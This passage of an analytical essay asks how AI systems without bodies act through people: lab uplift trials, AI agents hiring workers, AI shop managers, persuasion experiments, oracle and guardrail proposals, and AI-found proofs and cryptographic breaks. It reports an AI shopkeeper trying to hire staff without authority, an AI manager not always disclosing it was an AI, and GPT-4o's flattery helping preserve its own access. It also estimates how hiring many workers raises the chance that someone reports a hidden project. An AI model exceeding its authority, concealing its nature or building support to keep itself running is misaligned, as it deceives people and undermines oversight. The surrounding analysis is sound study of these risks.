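The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In terms of the toy model, adding a person reduced *p*. Some novices may have asked poor questions, and others may have rejected correct answers, much as the language models in the simulated kitchen often overrode good suggestions from a specialised controller. A model can take a written test without the person, but a laboratory that depends on people's hands still needs someone to do the work, so a novice's poor questions also harm the experiment.

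AI gives people a similar advantage in writing plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts who used AI to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed.

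That last result and the Active Site trial could both be right, even though heavier use of AI did not reliably predict success at growing cells in the trial. Heavier users there had an estimated 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval was wide, from 0.71 to 2.73. Heavier use might also be a sign of persistence, which would help a person with or without AI. AISI's summary gives no success rates for its laboratory studies, so it is hard to say how much weight they deserve.

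Part of the difference between test and laboratory results appears before anyone handles equipment. *LABBench2* (2026) revises a popular set of biology questions to make the tasks more realistic. For example, a model may have to write its own answer instead of choosing one from a list, or find the relevant file first. The models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older version. The tasks involved no physical work, so the whole decline was in *p*.

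### Did the hands fail, or the advice?

Many people attributed the Active Site result to *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is gained through practice and hard to put into words. Most cyclists could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride a bicycle on the first try. If laboratory work is like this, better advice will not help novices much, and an AI's influence will be limited by the skill of the people it advises.

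Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how someone holds and moves things. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Novices have trouble noticing a wrong answer or thinking of the right follow-up question, whereas an experienced biologist can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

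The results for individual tasks point the other way, however. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, and AI seemed to help most with this task. The trial's designers had expected novices to find it hard because biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor. The AI group fell behind at only one step, the completion of a different task, DNA assembly. Part of that task is choosing components and a method on a computer, which sounds like something a language model should be good at.

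In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute RAND went back to the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to have happened during the lab work.

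But many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person had used in their last attempt:

| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
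| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual step was at most 41%. The true rate could be lower because the 31 people with a wrong component or method might also have been clumsier, and there is no way to know how they would have done with the right plan.

By a rough calculation, eliminating either the planning errors or the failures at the bench would have roughly doubled the number of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right components and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If their plans had stayed the same but nobody had failed at the bench, there would have been 29.

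Some of the wrong plans may have come from participants asking vague questions or ignoring a correct answer, but the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed them recommending the wrong components. This matters for the limiting version of the claim, because the AI's own mistakes were part of what made it seem unable to accomplish much through novices. A more capable model could correct those mistakes with the same people and equipment.

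In an early version of their experiment, the Los Alamos researchers let volunteers show their equipment to a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button, an instruction they couldn't have followed however dexterous they were. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

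### Newer models

The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also handle badly written questions much better, which should help novices in particular. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think that a future trial could find a larger benefit. If newer models removed every planning mistake but did not improve people's manual skill, the rough calculation above suggests that successes in DNA assembly would double, and the manual step would then be the main obstacle.

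A model might also help with the manual step by working out why an attempt failed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this ability, with 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw results. Such results are often ambiguous or contradictory, unlike the tidy charts that scientists select for publication. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in some respects, but that models still fall short in others.

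These tests assessed advice that nobody carried out in a laboratory. Active Site, Los Alamos and AISI all did their laboratory work with models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a trial that repeats it with 2026 models. It is plausible that AI now helps novices considerably more than it did in the trial, but nobody has shown this.

Trials like this are slow. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes on the website of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. It cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti would like to see such trials about twice a year. He also warns that their results depend on users' skill as well as on the model, so they may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

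The closest thing to a repeat with a newer model is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which took place entirely on computers. It randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

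This is close to the experiment needed to test the limiting version, since the task and the time allowed stayed fixed while the model improved. The effect grew noticeably. But the pilot was small and the task needed no manual skill, so the result shows how quickly better advice can improve outcomes where *s* is not a problem. The same improvement in the model would presumably produce a smaller gain in a laboratory.

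### More ideas than experiments

Scientists, who are much better at laboratory work than novices, also act on an AI's suggestions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use, but scientists exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. An AI without a laboratory can therefore already influence which experiments take place.

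Liao and colleagues found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They did not necessarily accept the other answers without question, since they may have checked them in other ways or ignored them. Even so, they supervised the AI's advice better than Kaufman supervised his App Store instructions.

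When people are willing and skilled, both *q* and *s* can be high, and the main constraint becomes how much time they have. In the survey of 637 scientists mentioned earlier (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues 2026, in *AI in Science*), many said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Although 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, about 25% said theirs had shrunk.

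Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Outputs are harder to check in some fields than in others. Formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, but to test a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and try it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

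A rule from engineering, Amdahl's law, describes this kind of bottleneck. If a fraction *f* of a project becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the project takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

of its original time. In the example from *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses make up 5% of a project. If AI does both 100 times faster, the project still takes 0.95 + 0.0005, or about 95%, of the time it took before. Even if those steps became instantaneous, the saving could not exceed 5%.

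This is a good argument for the limiting version, but it depends on the other 95% staying the same. Better advice could shorten that part too, by making some experiments unnecessary. For instance, if a laboratory normally tries ten candidate drugs before one works, and an AI's ranking reduces this to five, the testing takes half as long even though nobody works faster. The survey cannot show how often this happens, because it covered bottlenecks and backlogs, not how many experiments each discovery took.

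Laboratories could also find more people to do experiments. Automated equipment can still do only a few kinds of experiment, but Kaufman's teleoperated workers might do some of the others, and a growing backlog gives laboratories a reason to recruit them. The Active Site results suggest that recruiting more people would not have achieved much in mid-2025. Taken at face value, the figures for growing cells mean that AI produced about one extra competent person for every seven recruits. More than half of the recruits would have learned to grow cells without AI, from the internet and several weeks of practice.

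Kaufman thinks the spread of teleoperation would be mostly bad, though very productive. He mainly worries that it would make advances in AI lead to further advances faster, leaving society less time to decide how to respond. By Amdahl's law, teleoperation could do this only to the extent that physical work holds back AI research. Building data centres takes a lot of physical work, but speeding up a program, as METR's participants did, takes almost none.

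## People an AI hires or persuades

Somebody who asks an AI how to fix a boiler already wants the boiler fixed. But an AI might also need help from people who have no interest in its goal, and it would have to pay or persuade them. In the toy model, compliance *q* was close to 1 for willing users, but for everyone else it depends on what the AI offers or says.

Hiring and persuasion both work through text or speech, so neither requires a body. However, the people an AI approaches can refuse, ask what the job is for, do it badly or tell somebody about it.

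### How an agent hires somebody

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can pay people to do jobs. The software developer Alexander Liteplo launched it in February 2026. An agent uses it through tool calls, much as a model would change a price in a shop's database, and the site publishes instructions for agents.

The agent posts a task with a description, a price and a number of places. One example task in the documentation pays $35 for collecting a package from a post office, and another pays ten people $75 each to hold signs in Times Square. The agent reads the applications and accepts as many people as it has places for. It can also search the profiles by skill and hourly rate, message someone and agree terms directly.

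The platform uses *escrow*, holding the money until the job is finished. When an ordinary account hires a particular person, the platform returns a link to a payment page, and the agent or its owner pays in advance. Larger business accounts pay afterwards. The worker does the job and sends whatever proof the listing asked for, such as a photograph. If the agent or its owner approves the proof, the worker receives the money. If nobody responds, the platform pays the worker automatically, which in the documentation's example happens two days after the deadline. The agent can also open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews the case.

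RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, invites customers to "give your AI a body". It would be more exact to call the worker an intermediary, since a person has to accept each job. Other people may also have a say, including the owner who funds the account and the administrator who settles disputes.

Checking that a hired person has done a task can be harder than posting it. In March 2026 an agent named Lobsty Klawfman hired a Mexican content creator for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins reports in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human...* that, according to the agent's anonymous owners, it chose him from about 70 candidates. Wilkins also reports that the agent scolded him online for sending photographs instead of a video. The agent could not see photographs or videos, so its owners looked at them and described them to it. The worker later complained that he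 had worked for two days and had not been paid, while the agent's account stated that the money had left escrow.

Many current models can interpret images, so they could do more of this checking themselves, though a picture of a lobster in the sea doesn't prove who put it there.

### Registered workers and real jobs

The platform says more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, a count quoted in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026). The platform's front page in December listed over 787,000 profiles. Most of the growth came almost immediately, since the platform was already reporting 539,000 registered workers two weeks after its launch.

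There are far fewer jobs than registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, of which only 168 were still open. One listing can ask for hundreds of people, so the 303 offered 12,049 places in total, or about one for every 45 registered workers. People seem to have filled only about 295 of those places. A listing's status is also a poor guide to whether anybody did the work, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no place filled.

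*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a second audit, on 31 May, of 981 records, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing promotional posts and people's advertisements for their own services left 779 real tasks, of which 404 were already cancelled. Some of the people who cancelled may have found help elsewhere, so a cancelled listing isn't necessarily a failed one. Although RentAHuman is a site for renting human bodies, only 48.5% of the tasks required physical action.

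Most of the demand also appears to come from people. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labeled as coming from a human, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Nobody can verify these labels from the public data, and they could be wrong in either direction. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through the platform's software channels, which agents use, but all 99 were labeled "human". People may have posted some of them through those channels, and some agents may use the ordinary website without leaving a trace.

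Liteplo's account is similar. He told Pérez Colomé (2026), in the El País article *Hire a human*, that most listings come from humans "who run or use agents". In February, heise online's *Rent a human* reported that both people and agents were writing requests, and that some requests were nonsense that probably served to add to the hype.

In October, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours, for a fee of $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The artist Peter Weiler, not an AI, had posted the job to test the platform. Another listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason.

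Like the courier in the reply to Cegłowski, the person in Porto was willing to do a job without knowing what it was for. But walking in circles is legal and took only ten minutes, and more people would presumably have refused an odder request, so the case doesn't show that people would do anything for €9.

For small jobs like these, finding willing people doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The February listings offered a median of $25 per worker and attracted a median of 29 applications. Applying takes little effort, however, and some jobs failed after people applied. A WIRED reporter named Rogers tried the site for two days and earned nothing. According to The Decoder, he took a taxi to collect flyers he was to put up for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

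The audits give good evidence that an AI can reach people who will do physical errands for money, but much weaker evidence that AIs do so at any significant scale. YeckehZaare found that 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical action, compared with about 45% of those with a human label. We would expect this difference if agents hire people mainly for physical work. But a few requesters may account for it, and it may also reflect the large share of research fieldwork among the agents' listings, so YeckehZaare doesn't treat it as confirmed.

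AIs could come to do more through the people they hire. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists a team of three and describes a trial of a laundromat with an AI manager. It also describes paying people to record household chores, which robotics companies use as training data. If this data helps robots do the chores, the people hired to record them will have helped AIs do more through robots as well.

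### An AI as an employer

A company can also give an AI an ongoing role as a manager. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, once tried to hire a security officer without the authority to do so. Less than a year later, Andon Labs gave that authority to another agent, Luna. Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026.

Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and other sites, interviewed 20 candidates by phone and made offers to a handful of them, some after about three minutes on the phone. The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed. Luna rejected other candidates with strong computer science backgrounds because they had no retail experience. It confirmed that it was an AI when candidates asked, but Good Morning America reports, citing Andon's website, that it did not always mention this at the start.

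Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This makes the shop a less direct test of whether people would work for an AI, because an applicant who trusts Andon Labs to pay the wages has little reason to worry about whether Luna is a reliable boss.

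Luna can also fire people. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna did so once, after a reminder of its own rules. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical. Luna's only instruction was to make a profit, which the shop had not done.

An AI manager may have less influence over its staff than its title suggests. One employee of Luna, an AI that manages a shop, told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Luna can watch the shop through security cameras, but a worker with little supervision has a lot of freedom to decide how, or whether, to carry out an instruction.

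Workers can also notice mistakes. At a café Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, also mentions 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona ordered for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

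These cases show a bodiless system causing people to act in the physical world, though not to do anything harmful. They are also relevant to whether an AI's access stays fixed. Andon Labs expanded from a vending machine to shops and a café with staff in about a year, partly because the vending machine was doing so well that it had become boring. But Andon Labs is in the business of testing AI agents, and Petersson says it wants to find out how they fail, so its willingness to let an AI hire people is not a good guide to what an ordinary retailer would do.

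### Jobs that depend on several people

An AI could do more by hiring several people, but each extra person is another who might fail. Suppose an agent is organising a street festival that needs ten jobs done, and each hired person has a 90% chance of doing theirs properly. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten jobs go well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Hiring two people for each job, so that either can make up for the other's failure, raises the chance of success to 99% for each job and about 90% for the whole festival.

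An AI with enough money can get reliable results from unreliable people by hiring more of them, but then more people know about the project. If each has an independent 2% chance of raising concerns with an outsider, the chance that at least one does so rises from about 18% with ten people to 33% with twenty. The added risk matters for a project that people would stop if they heard about it, but not for a street festival.

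The agent also has to keep track of everyone it deals with. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent requests to an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson said it does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Separate copies of the agent might handle separate people better, but they would have to coordinate.

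An AI's budget also limits how much work it can hire people to do. At the median February price of $25, $10,000 would pay for 400 small jobs. An AI that could earn its own money could hire more people without anyone deciding to fund it, and a more capable AI would probably earn more. Andon Market has been losing the money of the people who set it up, so it is not yet an example.

### Changing opinions

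Persuading people costs less than paying them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports the largest published experiments on persuasion. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model that argued for one side and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their answers with a control group's.

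The most persuasive arrangement moved opinions by about 16 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, so being able to respond to a person's objections seems to help. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

These experiments come close to testing whether *q* depends on capability, though they measure changes in opinion rather than action. The effect grew by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model. By that estimate, a model trained with 100 times as much computation would shift opinions about 3 points further. The increase is modest, which gives the limiting version some support.

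Other factors mattered more than model size. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to made little difference. A system's persuasiveness can therefore change a lot without much change in its general capability, and a forecast based only on size could miss this.

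The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Cegłowski's critics could point out that people were persuaded by arguments they had good reason to doubt. However, participants had little reason to check the claims, since they faced no consequences for being wrong.

An earlier experiment found a more lasting effect. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A model then presented evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group that talked to the model about something else, and the effect was just as large two months later. Perhaps specific evidence against a specific belief is harder to forget than a one-sided case about a policy, but the two studies differ in too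 many ways to be sure.

Elections are a harder test because people have usually heard the arguments before. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes experiments in which models argued for candidates in real campaigns. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. A person who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 still votes the same way, so a shift of this size would change votes mainly among people who were nearly undecided.

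### From opinions to actions

All of these experiments measured what people reported on a screen. An AI that needs somebody to carry a parcel or change a company's policy has to change what that person does, and a change of opinion may not lead to any action. Many people who support better flood defences, for example, have never been to a council meeting about them.

Averages also don't show how much the effect varies between people, which matters most here. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points on average, everybody might have moved by 10 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 100 and the rest not at all. The first result might produce no volunteers and the second several. An AI that needed only one helper would care about the most persuadable person, whereas a political campaign would care more about the average.

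*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) measured how often people gave the answer a persuader argued for. In the experiment, 1,242 people took part in an online quiz in which correct answers earned money. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz-taker towards a right or wrong answer. People followed the model about 8 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders, who could also earn money by succeeding.

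This result is a reason to take AI persuasion seriously, but it doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It appears to contradict the prediction because following the model cost quiz-takers money when it argued for a wrong answer. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople, and the sums were small. The quiz-takers also had little time to answer and could not ask a friend.

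Very little is known about how well an AI can persuade people to take serious personal risks, such as giving up a job or breaking an employer's rules. Researchers can ethically ask people to risk a small payment, but they cannot randomly assign some of them to an AI that tries to persuade them to give away their savings. Individual cases can show that somebody did something drastic after talking to an AI, but they rarely show what that person would have done otherwise, or how many others had similar conversations and did nothing.

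The effects could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. Participants agreed to spend several minutes talking to an AI, while most people can close the window. But an assistant that someone uses every day has many more chances to influence them than a single experimental conversation does, and the user may have come to trust it.

Persistence can also backfire. When the WIRED reporter on RentAHuman hesitated over one job, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He wrote that the messages "gave me the ick" and later described them to WIRED's readers. A better persuader would probably have stopped sooner, so this failure may become less common as systems improve.

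### Two crowds and a protest

AI outputs can also lead people to act when nobody has hired them or tried to persuade them. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a language model that drew hundreds of people to an imaginary Halloween parade "without even trying". The crowd gathered in the centre of Dublin on 31 October 2024, and the police had to tell people that no parade was coming.

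The model played a smaller part in this than the description suggests. A website that listed Halloween events published an article about the parade. Its owner told reporters that the listing was a mistake, not a hoax, and that people wrote the site's articles with help from AI. Readers found the article through search engines and shared it on social media. The listing was easy to believe because it named Macnas, a real Irish company known for its Halloween parades.

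A person could have made the same mistake without AI, though AI makes it easier to produce articles that nobody checks. The people who came only had to spend an evening in town. The example shows that a false statement can draw a large crowd if it reaches enough people and acting on it takes little effort. It provides almost no evidence about how people would respond to more demanding requests, or about what an AI could do on purpose.

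The storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares also mention was deliberate. It came from the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents each have a computer and share a group chat. In 2025 the project's human organisers asked the agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents planned an event in a San Francisco park and publicised it online, and about two dozen people came.

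The agents needed a human volunteer to run the event on the day, and they fell well short of their target. People probably came partly because AI agents had organised it, and that novelty will attract fewer people as such events become common. Still, the agents brought strangers to a set place and time using only text and an internet connection. The strict version of the claim allows for this, but it is evidence against the view that an AI without a body cannot organise people in the physical world.

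The protests over GPT-4o are more relevant to whether a system's access stays fixed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model and others because they preferred it for their work. Within days, OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the protests to the model's tendency to flatter its users, and write that the protests surprised various OpenAI researchers.

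There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to stay in use, but its conversations with users helped change a decision about whether they could keep talking to it. In the earlier notation, its outputs affected *a*, its own access, although nobody intended this. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a capable AI could do if it deliberately built up support.

The protests over GPT-4o had an effect partly because OpenAI had little reason to resist them. Offering an older model to paying customers was fairly cheap and kept some of them from leaving. OpenAI might have refused if it had thought the model was dangerous. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, after reporting that only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day.

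## Systems that only answer questions

An AI that hires couriers or changes a shop's prices has obvious ways to affect the world. A harder case for critics of the objection is an AI that has no software tools or money and makes no requests. It answers a typed question, then does nothing until someone asks another. Researchers have been proposing such systems for well over a decade, often as a safer way to benefit from very capable AI.

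### Oracles, tools, services and Scientist AI

Some proposals for question-answering systems limit the AI's access to the world, some try to build it without goals of its own, and some do both.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls a question-answering system an *oracle*. An oracle may still be an agent with goals, and its safety then depends on how little it can do besides answer. Bostrom worried that such an oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the reader rather than their truth. As a partial remedy, he suggested asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with many problems in mathematics.

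Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 to leave out the goals instead. His model for a *tool AI* was Google Maps, which displays a good route and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would calculate the best action and take it, whereas a tool would only show the user that action, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences. Yudkowsky replied that a driver can judge a route at a glance, but a plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, and the tool would need information about what people care about to choose which ones to show them.

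The essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons in 2016 why AI tools would become agents. The first is commercial, because a trading firm whose tool waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to a firm whose agent trades immediately. The second is that agents should be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

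Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the tool idea to an economy of AI services. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate, which would handle multilingual puns but would still only translate. Drexler's proposal removes lasting goals but still gives each service whatever access its job requires, and some services would advise governments or run election campaigns. Alexander wondered whether designers can separate agency from thought, since people think partly by deciding what to read and whom to ask. He also expected agents to be more effective, which would create pressure to build them. Drexler disagreed about the pressure, although he assumed that somebody would eventually build such an agent.

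Gwern has been right so far on the commercial point. Companies began with chatbots that produced only text and then connected them to software, and a single model now translates, writes code and proves theorems. This is evidence of what customers will pay for, but not that a system without tools would have been dangerous.

The most recent of these proposals, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, removes both goals and access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions, attaching probabilities to its answers. To keep it from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, or restrict it to questions about hypothetical situations. They propose using it for scientific research,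 for research on building smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail for AI agents.

Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail would give it back some access to the world. Suppose it estimates the chance that an agent's next action will do harm, and a program blocks any action with an estimate above 1%. If the agent tries to make a payment and the Scientist AI answers "0.02", the program stops the payment without anybody reading the answer. The answer therefore has an actuator, although one that can only block actions. Gwern's commercial argument also applies, because a company with a very good Scientist AI could add a few tools and sell it as an agent.

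### A proof on a page

A system that only answers questions can produce some results in full, without anyone having to carry them out. A mathematical proof is finished once the system has written it down correctly, whereas an idea for a new drug achieves little until a laboratory has tested it.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On larger grids both are sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for a 20-by-20 grid. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and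 Valiant conjectured that none exists.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain what the proof establishes. A shortcut would count as fast if the number of additions and multiplications it needed for an *n*-by-*n* grid were at most about *n*^*k* for some fixed *k*, which is the same as 2^(*k* log *n*). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

2^(*C* (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations on large grids, for some constant *C*. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, no fast shortcut is possible. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, about four hours later according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. It has a slightly weaker exponent of 5/4.

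Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows. Anthropic's researchers only helped improve the presentation and posted the files online. Research models often run software while they work, so this one was probably not a pure question-answering system. But its output was text, and a system that could only print text could have delivered the same proof.

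A mathematician who relies on a new theorem usually has to trust the author or spend weeks reading the proof. Lean removes most of that burden, though experts may still need to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses this difficulty. In the toy model, *s* is close to 1 because a reader needs no manual skill to use a proof, and compliance means believing something that a computer has already checked.

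An AI's answer can have an effect even if its readers don't understand it. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs were understood by anyone yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for many years. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help, so she asked OpenAI's Astra to piece together claims scattered through the text.

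The effects of VP ≠ VNP outside mathematics have been small. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the result raised his confidence in the related, more famous conjecture P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% after the same two companies refuted another conjecture. Researchers who were looking for a fast way to compute the permanent can stop. All of these effects depend on people reading or hearing about the result and changing their minds.

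### Weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that people believe are hard. If a proof showed that one of these problems was easier than they thought and provided a method for solving it, anyone with a computer could use that method to attack systems that rely on the problem.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so a sceptic could run the code and check whether it recovered the secret keys. If anybody had been relying on the scheme, a criminal could have run the same code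 to recover their keys.

Later in the year, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people do rely on. Only a small group has seen the methods, but the news helped reduce the value of cryptocurrencies by about $200 billion within 24 hours. The order of events shows that people did much of this.

The researchers were testing what unreleased models could do. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Rumours were already circulating by late November. In Aaronson's satirical dialogue *Every call* (2026), a man from a financial newsletter interrupts Thanksgiving dinner to ask whether the AI companies have broken RSA, a common encryption method.

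On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries a significant threat in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms.

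Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) describes how Prince told his followers on the night of 2 December, before the British confirmation, to assume the discoveries affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the mathematics that Bitcoin uses to authorise payments. Asked whether somebody had cracked a standard form of RSA, he wrote "There are things worse than that", and later deleted the reply. Bitcoin fell from about $59,300 shortly after his posts to about $50,900 the next morning. The fall also forced traders who had borrowed to buy cryptocurrency out of more than $2 billion of positions. Exchanges generally close such positions automatically, so part of this chain ran through actuators.

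Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued their joint statement only on 5 December, after most of the fall. They confirm the findings and say there is no immediate threat to the public, but do not name an algorithm or disclose their methods. Bitcoin rebounded from a low of about $41,400 to $44,600 after the statement, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), though The Rupture Brief reports that the gain had gone by mid-afternoon.

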